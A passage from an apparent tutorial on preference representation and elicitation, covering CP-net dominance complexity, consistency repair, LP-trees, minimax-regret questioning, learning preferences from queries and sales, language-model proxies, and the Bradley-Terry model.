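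- *Leave some conflicts open.* The rule can refuse to compare alternatives on which the criteria disagree. But within any set of alternatives where it does resolve every conflict, a dictator reappears.
- *Give up independence or transitivity.* Without independence, a criterion may do better by misreporting its order. Without transitivity, the result is hardly a preference relation.

Asking only for the best alternatives instead of a full order changes little, because the choices imply an order and much the same argument applies to it.

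The theorem is less of an obstacle for someone who models a single person. A traveller for whom timing always comes first makes timing a dictator, which would be objectionable among voters but is acceptable among one person's criteria. The modeller also doesn't need a rule that works for all possible criteria. When transport and city conflict, the modeller can ask the traveller, who settled one such conflict with statement (d). The theorem matters more for a program that has to combine criteria from many sources with nobody available to ask. Its designer has to choose which requirement to give up, and should tell users which one it was.

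## Comparing and optimising: how hard the questions are

With twelve trips, a program can answer any question about the traveller's preferences by going through them all. With a million, it has to work from the compact description. How long that takes depends on the question and on the language the description is written in. In a CP-net without cycles, for example, finding the best trip is easy, but finding out whether one trip beats another can be very hard.

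### Comparing two alternatives in a CP-net

To show that a CP-net ranks A above B, a program has to find a sequence of improving flips from B to A. If the graph has no cycles and every attribute is yes-or-no, the length of such a sequence is limited. Once an attribute has its better value, it cannot flip again until one of its parents flips. An attribute can therefore flip at most one more time than its parents do in total.

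Suppose twenty attributes form a chain, each with the previous one as its only parent. The first can flip at most once, the second at most twice and so on, so no sequence has more than 210 flips. If each attribute instead has the previous two as parents, the limits for each attribute are 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and so on, which add up to 46,345 for all twenty. Each further attribute multiplies the total by about 1.6.

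Boutilier and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of a dominance query depends on the graph. Their results are for yes-or-no attributes with a limited number of parents:

| Graph | Difficulty of a dominance query |
| --- | --- |
| Tree (at most one parent per attribute) | quadratic time |
| Polytree (no loops, even if we ignore the direction of the arrows) | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
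| Polynomially many directed paths between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any graph without cycles | NP-hard, exact complexity unknown |

For trees, *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) later reduced the time to linear.

In the third and fourth rows, improving sequences are short enough for a program to check quickly, but finding one is still hard because the order of the flips matters. In the last row, the shortest sequence might be exponentially long and take too long to check, so nobody knows whether the problem belongs to NP. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, still described the question as open, and noted that the problem is already hard with three parents per attribute. According to *Preferences and Domination*, researchers had conjectured that dominance is PSPACE-complete both with and without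 cycles. The case without cycles appears to remain open as of late 2026.

For trees, Boutilier and colleagues give a method that never has to undo a flip. It starts from the alternative that is supposed to be worse and works towards the other, the target:

1. Cross out any attribute that already has its target value and has no children left. Repeat until there are no more.
2. If every attribute is crossed out, answer yes.
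3. Otherwise, look for an attribute that a flip would improve, while no flip would improve any of its remaining descendants. If there is none, answer no.
4. Flip that attribute and return to step 1.

Suppose a program must decide whether driving to city 2 now is better than flying there later. The city is the same in both trips, so the program crosses it out. The transport differs, and the car is better for a later trip, so the program changes the plane to the car and crosses out transport. It then changes later to now, and the answer is yes.

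For other graphs without cycles, the program has to try different flips and backtrack. It can shorten this search without losing any answers by listing the attributes with parents before children. If the last few already have their target values, the program can leave them unchanged, because the attributes earlier in the list do not depend on them. If the search still runs out of time, the program should treat the two alternatives as incomparable. It may then show the user an option it could have ruled out, but it won't discard one without proof that another is better.

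### Why comparing is as hard as planning

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a precondition, which must hold for the action to be possible, and one or more effects. The rule "if now, plane rather than car" becomes an action that is possible when the trip leaves now by car, and that changes the car to the plane. The trip's CP-net becomes six actions: one for timing, three for city and two for transport. A plan that leads from B to A is an improving sequence from B to A, so a program can use existing planning software to answer a dominance query.

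This translation, which Boutilier and colleagues noticed, shows that comparing alternatives is no harder than planning. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that it is just as hard by translating in the other direction, from any planning problem in a standard notation called STRIPS to a CP-net. Planning in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete, so dominance must be too. The translation takes several steps because a CP-net is more restrictive than a planning problem:

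1. *Prevent circles.* With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ states, so the shortest plan has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Another n attributes serve as a counter that goes up with every action and never comes down. No state can then recur, which makes the resulting preferences consistent.
2. *Split up the actions.* A flip changes only one attribute, while an action may change several. Each action therefore gets an extra attribute that means "in progress". One flip switches it on, the effects follow one at a time, and a last flip switches it off. No other action can start in the meantime.
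3. *Turn actions into rules.* The precondition becomes the condition of a preference, and the effect becomes the better value.
4. *Fill the gaps.* A CP-net has to rank an attribute's values in every situation, but the rules cover only some. Each attribute therefore gets a copy. When a rule allows a change, the copy changes first and the original follows. In all other situations, the two simply prefer to match.

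The goal beats the starting state in the finished net exactly when the planning problem has a solution.

Improving sequences in nets with cycles can be extremely long. Take three yes-or-no attributes, x, y and z, with these rules:

- z is better as yes if x and y are equal, and better as no if they differ.
- If z is yes, y is better as yes when x is no, and better as no when x is yes.
- If y is yes and z is no, x is better as yes.

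If all three attributes start at no, only one improving flip is available at each step. The sequence passes through all eight alternatives and ends, after seven flips, with yes for x and no for y and z. The same pattern with twenty attributes takes 1,048,575 flips, although the rules can be written in a few thousand symbols. However, a program that guesses each flip has to remember only the current alternative, and a standard theorem shows that a systematic search can replace the guessing with only moderately more memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE.

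The proof assumes that the net's conditions are written as logical formulas. In step 4, each copy depends on almost every other attribute, so its full table would have exponentially many rows. For nets with full tables, Fargier and Mengin report only that comparison is NP-hard.

### Checking and repairing consistency

The same translation shows that testing consistency is PSPACE-complete. If a series of actions can lead from a state back to itself, the corresponding preferences rank an alternative above itself. Nets whose graphs have no cycles are always consistent, so a modeller using one can skip the test.

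Inconsistency is common when several people contribute statements. Suppose a companion joins the traveller and says, "If by car, later rather than now, all else equal." This conflicts with the traveller's statement in the net, "now rather than later", and creates a cycle for every city. Dropping either statement removes the cycles, but dropping the companion's loses three direct comparisons, while dropping the traveller's loses six.

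*Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences* (Rauer, Basu and colleagues, 2026) compares discarding as few statements as possible with losing as few comparisons as possible. Its program finds some cycles, uses integer programming to choose the set of statements whose removal breaks them all with the least loss, and repeats until no cycles remain. In experiments on synthetic preferences, discarding the fewest statements also did fairly well at preserving comparisons. But the number of comparisons lost doesn't measure how much each person cares about them, so I would show the people involved the conflicting statements before deleting any.

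The method needs a graph with a node for every alternative, so twenty yes-or-no attributes require over a million nodes. Rauer and colleagues mention an option that takes less computation, removing cycles from the much smaller graph of attributes. This guarantees consistency but may discard statements unnecessarily. For example, it would drop one of the preferences of the diner who likes red wine with meat and white wine with fish, although these are consistent.

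### Why ordering a list is easier

Answering a dominance query means determining whether A ranks above B in every ranking that satisfies the net. To order a list, a program needs only one such ranking. If the graph has no cycles, the program can compare two alternatives one attribute at a time, with parents before children, and rank them by the first attribute on which they differ. Each comparison takes linear time.

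Different orders of the attributes can produce different lists. In the earlier trip example, flying now to city 1 can appear above or below driving now to city 3, depending on the order used. Either list is acceptable because the CP-net does not rank this pair, but a user might mistake the higher position for a preference.

Trying a few of these rankings first can also avoid a long search for improving sequences. If one valid ranking places A below B, the net does not imply that A is preferred to B. If another places B below A, the two are incomparable.

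### Finding the best alternative under constraints

Without constraints, the forward sweep finds the best alternative in a CP-net without cycles. Once some combinations are forbidden, the sweep may return one of them. Finding any alternative that meets all the constraints can be NP-hard, even when preferences are ignored.

A program can combine the two tasks by trying alternatives in the order of a valid ranking and skipping partial choices that cannot meet the constraints. The first permitted alternative it reaches is undominated, since everything above it in the ranking is forbidden. Finding this alternative requires no dominance queries. To find all the undominated alternatives, the program continues down the ranking and compares each permitted alternative with those it has already kept.

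Suppose the flights to cities 1 and 3 have sold out. Taking the choices in the order "timing, transport, city", the program first reaches the plan to fly now to city 2 and keeps it. It then reaches the plan to drive now to city 3 and keeps that too, because flying to city 2 does not beat it. Each remaining plan loses to one of these two. If the traveller only wants a good plan quickly, the program can stop after the first.

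With weighted goals, comparing two alternatives is easy, but finding the best one is hard even without constraints. If every goal has a weight of 1, the best alternative scores the full total exactly when all the goals can hold together. Deciding whether a list of logical formulas can hold together is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so finding the best alternative is NP-hard. Variable elimination, described for GAI models, works well if the goals overlap little. Otherwise, a modeller can use an optimisation solver that keeps an upper limit on the best possible score. If the solver runs out of time with a plan worth 138 and a limit of 142, the traveller can lose at most four points by accepting that plan.

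### Retrieving the best records from a database

A shop usually stocks far fewer products than there are combinations of values, so a program can compare the products pair by pair. *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains* (Ciaccia, Martinenghi and Torlone, 2025) uses an operator called Best, which returns every record that no other record strictly beats. With 10,000 records there are about 50 million pairs to compare, so each comparison has to be quick.

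Preferences can be written as logical formulas that may use broader categories than the data. In one example, a customer prefers white wine to red, but prefers Amarone, a red, to white. Among wines from the Langhe region, the customer prefers aged to young. The shop has two Amarones, two bottles of Arneis (a white), a Barolo (a red) and a Canaiolo.

The customer's statements conflict on Amarone and Arneis. If the more specific statement takes priority, both Amarones rank above both bottles of Arneis. The general preference for white wine ranks Arneis above Barolo, so by transitivity the Amarones also rank above the Barolo. Best then returns the two Amarones and the Canaiolo, which no statement ranks below another wine.

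Two wines can be compared through a third that the shop does not stock. The customer also prefers wine from the province of Siena to wine from Asti, and part of Asti lies in Langhe. They rank an aged wine from that part below any wine from Siena and above a young wine from Langhe. The customer therefore prefers wine from Siena to young wine from Langhe, even if the shop has no aged wine from Asti. A program that looked for chains only among the database records would miss this comparison.

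Ciaccia and colleagues study two steps: giving priority to more specific statements and adding transitive consequences. They prove that applying these steps, in any order and any number of times, does not always make preferences both transitive and free of conflicts. Removing a conflict can break a chain of preferences, and completing the chain can bring a conflict back. They choose to guarantee transitivity and minimise the remaining conflicts. This seems sensible for a shop, because a cycle of strict preferences could leave Best with nothing to return.

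### What each language makes easy

Fargier and Mengin bring many of these results together in a map of how hard the questions are in different languages. The table below shows part of it. "General statements" can have free attributes and compare several attributes at once, so they can express all five of the traveller's preferences. The entries for CP-nets with cycles assume that the conditions are formulas.

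| Question | General statements | CP-nets with cycles | CP-nets without cycles | LP-trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are the preferences consistent? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | always | polynomial |
| Is A better than B? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard, but polynomial for polytrees | polynomial |
| In what order should a list appear? | no fast method known | no fast method known | polynomial | polynomial |
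| Is there an undominated alternative? | NP-complete | NP-complete | always, and easy to find | polynomial |
| Is A undominated? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

The last question is easy in every column because a program only has to check whether any single statement leads from A to something else. If none does, no chain can start at A.

LP-trees look best in this table, but those with only one attribute per node cannot leave the traveller's two open pairs unranked. Languages also differ in how much space they need. Two of Fargier and Mengin's examples show how restricting a language can make a description exponentially longer.

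If attributes can be free, a single statement can express "yes rather than no on y, whatever the other n attributes". Otherwise we need a separate statement for each way the other attributes can differ between the two alternatives. Each of them can stay the same, change from yes to no, or change from no to yes, so we need 3ⁿ statements, which is 3,486,784,401 for twenty attributes.

A CP-net with full tables can be exponentially larger than the same preferences written as rules. Suppose yes is the better value for y if n conditions all hold, and no is better if any of them fails. This takes one rule for the case where they all hold, and one rule per condition for the case where it fails. A preference for each condition itself brings the total to 2n + 1 rules. In a CP-net, y depends on all n conditions, so its full table needs 2ⁿ rows. With twenty conditions, there are 41 rules, but the table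 for y has 1,048,576 rows.

### Compiling a model into an easier language

A designer can let people state their preferences in a general language and then compile, or translate, them into one that allows quick answers. The translation may be slow and its output large, but the program does it before the user asks any questions.

The traveller's five statements translate exactly into the LP-tree mentioned earlier, in which city and transport share a node below "now" but have separate nodes below "later". To compare two plans, the program follows one path through at most three nodes and doesn't have to search for a chain of statements.

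The joint node keeps the translation exact, but it can also make the tree very large. A node with k yes-or-no attributes has to order 2ᵏ combinations, and if all the attributes are in one node, the tree is just a list of all the alternatives. Compilation therefore works best when only a few attributes trade off against each other and the program will run many queries on the same preferences. It is less useful for a one-time website visitor whose preferences keep changing.

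Fargier and Mengin also describe an algorithm that looks for a complete LP-tree that has at most k attributes per node and agrees with all the statements. For a fixed k, choosing the attributes at each node is quick, but the tree can have exponentially many nodes. Deciding whether such a tree exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of statements. A program can use the tree to order a list, but the tree may rank pairs that the statements leave open, so the program should not present all of its comparisons as the user's own.

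### Asking a language model instead

Language models can answer preference questions without any of these algorithms. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models recognise when the information given does not determine the answer. The study gave rankings and partial orders to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, with 30 queries for each type of question. Newer models have superseded these four. A conventional program can answer all the questions in polynomial time, so computational hardness does not explain the models' errors.

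One task was to compare bundles of items, given a person's ranking of the single items. One bundle is better than another if we can pair each of its items with an item from the other bundle that the person likes no more, and likes less in at least one pair. If someone ranks four items A, B, C, D from best to worst, {A, C} beats {B, D}. But {A, D} and {B, C} are incomparable, because {A, D} contains both the best item and the worst.

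When one bundle was better in this sense, the models' accuracy was 100 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and type of ranking, and 85 per cent in the other. When the bundles were incomparable, accuracy never exceeded 20 per cent. In at least 80 per cent of these cases, the models chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, a lexicographic rule that nobody had given them. They did so even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained twenty.

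Choosing a reasonable default is arguably not an error if the model states its assumption, so Hosseini and colleagues scored such answers as correct in a second analysis. This raised accuracy by at most 17 percentage points. The models usually applied the default without mentioning it. Describing the items as dishes and the ranking as a person's taste in food made almost no difference.

The results were different for partial orders, where the models had to find a chain of stated comparisons between two items, much as in a dominance query. With 100 items and 150 comparisons, accuracy was as follows:

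| Model | A chain of nine settles the answer | No chain exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call the items incomparable, so their high scores in the last column do not show that they had ruled out a chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every chain that existed, but it still picked an item when there was no chain, often by counting how many others each item beat.

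Adding "not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice option raised all four models' accuracy to 100 per cent on pairs without a chain, but reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on pairs with a chain from 100 to 33 per cent. Letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by long lists when the answer was determined. It did not help with incomparable bundles, because the models wrote the lexicographic rule into their programs. A designer who uses a language model for such questions should therefore specify what counts as a preference between bundles and use an ordinary graph algorithm to search for chains.

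## Finding out preferences from questions and examples

The traveller volunteered five statements. Most people won't, so a program has to ask them questions or look at what they have chosen before. Answering questions takes time, and people answer some kinds more reliably than others.

### What each kind of question reveals

| Question | Example | What the answer reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank these values | "If you leave now, all else equal, plane or car?" | one row of a CP-net, but nothing about trade-offs |
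| Compare two alternatives | "Would you rather fly to city 1 or drive to city 3?" | which of two total scores is higher |
| Accept this gamble? | "Would you swap the confirmed flight to city 1 for a standby fare with a 0.7 chance of city 3?" | an upper or lower limit on a utility |
| Name a number | "At what chance of city 3 would the two be equally good?" | the utility itself, if the person can judge it accurately |

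Swing weights, used earlier for additive models, also require people to name numbers.

In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) consider comparisons easier to answer than questions about gambles. They also prefer questions about only a few attributes, for the reason given earlier, but they did not test how accurately people answer each type of question.

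Experience with university course allocation also counts against asking for numbers. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment by Eric Budish and Judd Kessler in which students entered a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses. The students made little use of the adjustments and sometimes seemed to make outright errors. Even an easy question can mislead, because changing its form can reverse the answer, as a later section shows.

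### Minimax regret

A program rarely needs to know every score. It can stop asking once it is sure that its recommendation is good enough, and minimax regret gives it a way to check. Let U be the set of utility functions that fit the person's answers so far. The regret of recommending x when y is available is the most that the person could lose by it:

R(x, y) = the maximum of u(y) − u(x) over all u in U.

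The maximum regret of x is the largest R(x, y) over all available alternatives y. The program recommends the alternative with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the flights to city 3 have sold out, and the traveller is leaving now and has not yet given statement (d), which ranks flying to city 1 above driving to city 3. In the program's model, city 3 is worth 15 points more than city 1, and flying is worth between 10 and 40 points more than driving. Only flying to city 1 or driving to city 3 can be best, because flying to city 1 beats flying to city 2, and driving to city 3 beats the other two drives.

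| Recommendation | Loss if flying is worth 10 | Loss if flying is worth 40 | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City 1 by plane | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| City 3 by car | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The program therefore recommends flying to city 1. If a possible loss of 5 points is acceptable, it needs no further questions.

Otherwise, it should ask whether the traveller would rather fly to city 1 or drive to city 3. The answer shows whether flying is worth more or less than 15 points, so either answer reduces the regret to zero. Asking whether flying is worth at least 25 points, the middle of the range, would be less useful. A "yes" would also reduce the regret to zero, but a "no" would leave a range of 10 to 25 and the same maximum regret of 5.

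Minimax regret needs no probabilities, which is useful when the program has no information about the person. But it also ignores any probabilities the program does have. If most similar travellers value flying at about 12 points, driving to city 3 is the better choice on average, but minimax regret still gives the same recommendation. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier instead start from probabilities for the unknown scores and choose the question whose answer should improve the decision most on average.

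### Regret with many attributes

Regret is harder to compute in a GAI model because a score depends on a combination's position on its table's scale multiplied by the length of that scale, and both numbers are unknown. But if each answer about positions concerns only one table, the program can first work out the largest possible loss in each table and treat it as a constant. The remaining problem is linear, with some whole-number variables, and standard solvers can handle it.

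Even so, the program cannot compare every pair of alternatives when there are billions of them. Braziunas and Boutilier use a loop:

1. Find the alternative with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of rivals.
2. Among all available alternatives, find the rival that could cause this recommendation the greatest regret.
3. If that regret is larger than the one from step 1, add the rival to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

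To choose a question, the program looks only at scores that affect the comparison between the recommendation and its strongest rival. It asks about the score for which halving the uncertainty could reduce regret most.

In the car-rental problem described earlier, most questioning strategies reduced the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Updating the recommendation took about a second. Local comparisons alone did less well, although they were very effective for about the first ten questions. Only strategies that also asked about complete alternatives reduced the maximum regret to zero.

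These figures are averages over 20 randomly generated users who never made a mistake. A single wrong answer can remove the person's true utility function from U, and the actual loss can then exceed the calculated regret, so a cautious designer would let people revise their answers.

### Learning a CP-net by asking

Braziunas and Boutilier assume that the program is given in advance which attributes belong in the same table. To learn a CP-net from scratch, a program must also find its structure, meaning which attributes are the parents of which.

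In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) study two types of question about alternatives described by yes-or-no attributes. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the person prefers one given alternative to another. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole CP-net and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the person answers with a pair of alternatives that the CP-net gets wrong.

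"Learning conditional preference networks with queries" proves that equivalence queries, in which the program proposes a net and the person gives a counterexample if it is wrong, are not enough on their own to learn nets without cycles efficiently. Suppose a person prefers "yes" for one of twenty attributes only when four particular others are all "yes". Those four could be any of 3,876 sets. If the program proposes the wrong set, the person can truthfully reply with a case in which only the attributes in that set are "yes", which rules out only that set. With membership queries, the program can instead ask about the person's preference in cases it chooses. It can start with one case where the other nineteen attributes are all "yes" and one where they are all "no", then narrow down where the preference changes. This finds each of the four attributes in at most five questions.

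Combining equivalence and membership queries works well even if most attributes are irrelevant. In one of Koriche and Zanuttini's examples, a household robot learns what its owner, Susan, likes to wear. She prefers a black jacket and black trousers. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt if they don't. Her CP-net has six rows and two arrows, so the robot needs at most nine equivalence queries (the number of rows and arrows, plus one). For each arrow, it also needs at most three membership queries if there are six attributes, or ten if there are a thousand.

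The robot picks an outfit using its current net, and if Susan changes one item, her correction serves as the counterexample, so she doesn't need to see a graph. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, doubt that equivalence queries have a reasonable use with human users, because customers of an online shop cannot check a whole CP-net. They also see little practical use for a system that keeps predicting preferences between arbitrary products and waits to be corrected. The objection seems weaker for the robot, because Susan has to get dressed anyway.

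Their own method uses only membership queries. If each attribute has at most one parent, two opposite test cases are enough to show whether it has one. To find the parent of transport, for example, a program that considers only cities 1 and 3 could ask:

1. "Leaving now for city 3, with hotel parking: plane or car?" The traveller says plane.
2. "Leaving later for city 1, without parking: plane or car?" The traveller says car, so timing, city or parking must be the parent.
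3. "Leaving later for city 3, with parking: plane or car?" The traveller says car. Only the timing differs from the first question, so timing is the parent.

For twenty yes-or-no attributes, this takes at most 135 questions, with 2 × 20 for the test cases and 5 for each of up to 19 arrows. Alanazi and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 40 questions. If some rows of the tables may be empty, their method needs twice as many questions, because answering "no" to "do you prefer A to B?" no longer means that the person prefers B.

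The method can fail without warning if an attribute has two parents. The program might first ask Susan which shirt she prefers with a black jacket and black trousers, then with a white jacket and white trousers. She would choose red both times, and the program would wrongly conclude that her choice of shirt depends on neither the jacket nor the trousers. To allow for two parents, the test cases must include every combination of values for every pair of the other attributes. Four cases are enough for three other attributes, but allowing k parents requires at least 2ᵏ cases for each attribute.

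People also skip questions or answer them wrongly. Asking the same question again may not help, so Alanazi and colleagues suggest asking about the same preference in other situations and taking the majority answer. This works if the errors are spread out. With no limit on the number of parents, a single unanswered question can make exact learning impossible, because when an attribute depends on all the others, each row of its table applies to only one pair of alternatives.

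### Learning priorities from comparisons

CP-nets are much harder to work with when a program has only a record of past comparisons and cannot ask for more. Alanazi and colleagues report earlier work showing that even checking whether a given net without cycles agrees with a set of comparisons is NP-hard if attributes may have two or more parents. The task is much easier when each recorded pair differs on only one attribute.

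Lexicographic models are easier to fit. In 2010, Booth and colleagues proposed a greedy method for LP-trees, which builds the tree from the top. At each node, it looks for an attribute whose values it can rank without contradicting any remaining comparison. It then sets aside the comparisons which that attribute decides and moves down. Suppose the traveller has made three choices:

- driving now to city 2 over driving later to city 3;
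- flying now to city 1 over driving now to city 3;
- flying now to city 3 over flying now to city 1.

City cannot come first, because the second choice would require city 1 to rank above city 3 and the third would require the reverse. Timing can come first, and it explains the first choice. Transport then explains the second choice, and city explains the third. For a simple list of attributes with fixed rankings, the method never has to backtrack, because moving a conflict-free attribute to the top of any list that fits all the comparisons leaves a list that still fits.

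The result may still be wrong. Transport could also have come first here, and that tree would rank flying later above driving now. The program needs another comparison to choose between the two trees.

When the data contain errors, there may be no list that fits every comparison, so the aim is to find one that fits as many as possible. Moussa and Liu cite a proof by Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon that this task is NP-hard. It is difficult partly because priorities can form a cycle. If a person usually chooses the cheaper flight over the faster one, the faster over the more comfortable, and the more comfortable over the cheaper, any order of the three attributes contradicts at least one of these tendencies. With many attributes and many overlapping cycles, choosing which tendencies to contradict is itself NP-hard.

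Moussa and Liu's exact algorithm avoids trying every order of the attributes. A comparison stays undecided while its two alternatives tie on every attribute considered so far, so which comparisons are undecided depends on which attributes have been considered but not on their order. For ten attributes, the algorithm can therefore consider 1,024 sets instead of 3,628,800 orders. The number of sets still doubles with each additional attribute.

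They tested the exact algorithm on up to a million comparisons generated from a random lexicographic list, with 15 per cent reversed. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best lists found so far, came within one percentage point of the exact algorithm's accuracy on new comparisons, and a simple greedy method was the least accurate. The exact algorithm was also faster than the genetic one. Because the data came from a lexicographic list, the test does not show how well such lists describe people's preferences.

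### Learning from past sales

Online shops often have a record of what customers bought but not of what they rejected. In *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018) assume that customers are at least as likely to end up with an alternative as with any they rank lower. They then look for an LP-tree that ranks the items sold as high as possible on average.

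Their small example, recast as trips, has 45 sales:

| | Plane | Car | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City 3 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| City 1 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| City 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The method ranks the cities by total sales, and ranks the plane above the car because it had 24 sales to the car's 21. To decide which attribute matters more, it compares trips that have the most popular value for only one attribute. City 3 by car sold 9 times, while the flights to the other two cities sold 7 times on average, so the method puts city first. The average rank of a sold trip is 3.11 with city first, compared with 3.22 with transport first.

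Fargier and colleagues prove that the method finds the right tree if there are enough examples and customers behave as assumed. The assumption about customers is strong because sales also depend on what was available. If flights to city 3 often sell out, a program may rank them low even though travellers like them. A shop that keeps stock records could leave out periods when popular items were unavailable. Pooling customers with different tastes can also produce a ranking that suits none of them, so Fargier and colleagues suggest grouping similar customers first.

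### Language models that ask the questions

Language models let people describe what they want in their own words. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask about people's taste in films. They started with complete written profiles. A larger model arranged the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question for each fact. They then removed the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. The smaller model learned from these partial profiles to ask the question that would restore the next missing fact.

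In the test, the model could ask up to ten questions. It asked first about genres and periods, then directors, then details such as special effects. The researchers compared its profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, two measures of overlap between texts. Training raised the ROUGE score from 0.4 to 0.68 and the BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49.

Another language model simulated each user by answering from the original profile, which a language model had written from a real person's film ratings. The scores also rose when a better-trained simulator answered the same questioner, so they partly measure how well the simulator answers. Overlap with a profile doesn't show whether someone would enjoy the recommended films.

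### Language models that answer for the person

Soumalias and colleagues used a language model to answer questions on a student's behalf. They started from a course allocation system in which students enter values for courses and then answer comparisons between schedules. A neural network for each student learns from these answers to predict the value of any schedule. In the new version, the student writes one description, for example that two courses cover similar topics or that laboratory sessions should be in the morning, and the language model uses it to answer about 300 comparisons.

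The test worked as follows:

1. A simulator generated students with known values for every schedule, along with forms containing mistakes like those that real students had made in the laboratory.
2. A language model turned each student's true values into a first-person description without exact numbers.
3. The proxy read the description and chose between pairs of schedules. A template made it list the relevant preferences before each choice, including which courses went well together and which could replace each other.
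4. The neural network learned from the form and the proxy's answers, using a method that tolerates errors.
5. The system gave each student the five courses with the highest predicted value.

On average, the students' schedules were worth 19.3 per cent more to them than schedules based on the forms alone. Of the students, 74 per cent got a better schedule and 26 per cent got a worse one. In the same simulation, the existing system's gain was 14.2 per cent when the student answered 20 comparisons.

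The proxy chose correctly only about 72 per cent of the time. Without the template its accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, and the gain shrank to 3.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Soumalias and colleagues also replaced the proxy with random answers of a fixed accuracy:

| Accuracy of each answer | Change in the value of the schedule |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
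| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

The student's true values provably minimise the training error whenever the accuracy is above 50 per cent, but the last row shows that this guarantee is not enough in practice. Independent errors at 70 per cent accuracy gave a larger gain than the real proxy did at 72 per cent. The proxy's errors may therefore follow a pattern, such as repeatedly leaving out the same preference, which would make them harder to average out than random errors.

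The gain also depends on how badly students fill in their forms. When the researchers halved the simulated mistakes, the improvement was only 3.9 per cent and no longer significant. They also assumed unlimited places in every course, so no student missed a preferred course because it was full.

The biggest uncertainty is how closely the model-written descriptions resemble what real students would write. The model that wrote them had the student's complete and exact values, while real students may forget a preference, describe it vaguely or not have formed it yet. Results were similar when the student and the proxy were different language models, but neither was a person. The main experiments used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the stronger o1 exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in a pilot. Current models would therefore probably misread fewer descriptions, but they still could not recover a preference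 that the student left out.

Huang and colleagues designed similar proxies for bidders in combinatorial auctions, where a misunderstanding could cost the bidder money. In either setting, a system could also ask the person to answer a few of the proxy's comparisons, especially those that decide between the best candidates. Any disagreements would show where to correct the description before the system commits to a schedule or a bid.

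## Learning preference models from noisy comparisons

The methods in the last section fit one model to a person's answers and treat errors only as an obstacle. But the same traveller may choose the plane on Monday and the car on Tuesday, and a thousand people comparing two alternatives rarely all agree. Random utility models use this variation, estimating how far apart two alternatives are in utility from how often people choose one over the other.

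### From random utility to Bradley–Terry

A random utility model gives each alternative a fixed score and adds a random error to it each time a person chooses. The person picks the alternative with the higher total. The alternative with the higher fixed score can still lose, but this happens less often when the gap between the scores is larger.

The exact probabilities depend on the distribution of the errors. Independent errors with a Gumbel distribution, in which an error is below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)), give the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let d = s(A) − s(B) be A's lead.

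1. If A's error is t, A wins when B's error is below t + d. The probability of that is exp(−exp(−t − d)).
2. To get the overall chance, multiply this by the density of A's error, exp(−t)·exp(−exp(−t)), and integrate over all t.
3. Substituting z = exp(−t) leaves the integral of exp(−z(1 + exp(−d))) from z = 0 to infinity, which is 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

Hence

P(A ≻ B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

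A lead of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. This curve rises gradually, unlike a semiorder, which has a sharp threshold for noticing a difference.

A program finds the scores by maximising the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the choices people made. Suppose 100 travellers compare flying now to city 1 with driving now to city 3, and 73 choose the flight. If d is the flight's score minus the drive's, the likelihood is proportional to σ(d)⁷³ · σ(−d)²⁷. It is highest when σ(d) = 0.73, so the flight's score is about 1 higher than the drive's. With many alternatives, the program maximises the sum of log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) over all comparisons.

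Adding 10 to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Doubling every score doubles those differences and so changes the probabilities. The noise therefore sets the unit, and one option's lead over another measures how reliably people choose it, which can differ from how much better they think it is. If a shop sells the same ticket for €100 and €101, nearly everyone takes the cheaper one, so its estimated lead is large even though it saves them only one euro. If everyone takes it, the likelihood keeps rising as the lead grows, so no finite lead maximizes it.

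### Reward models for language models

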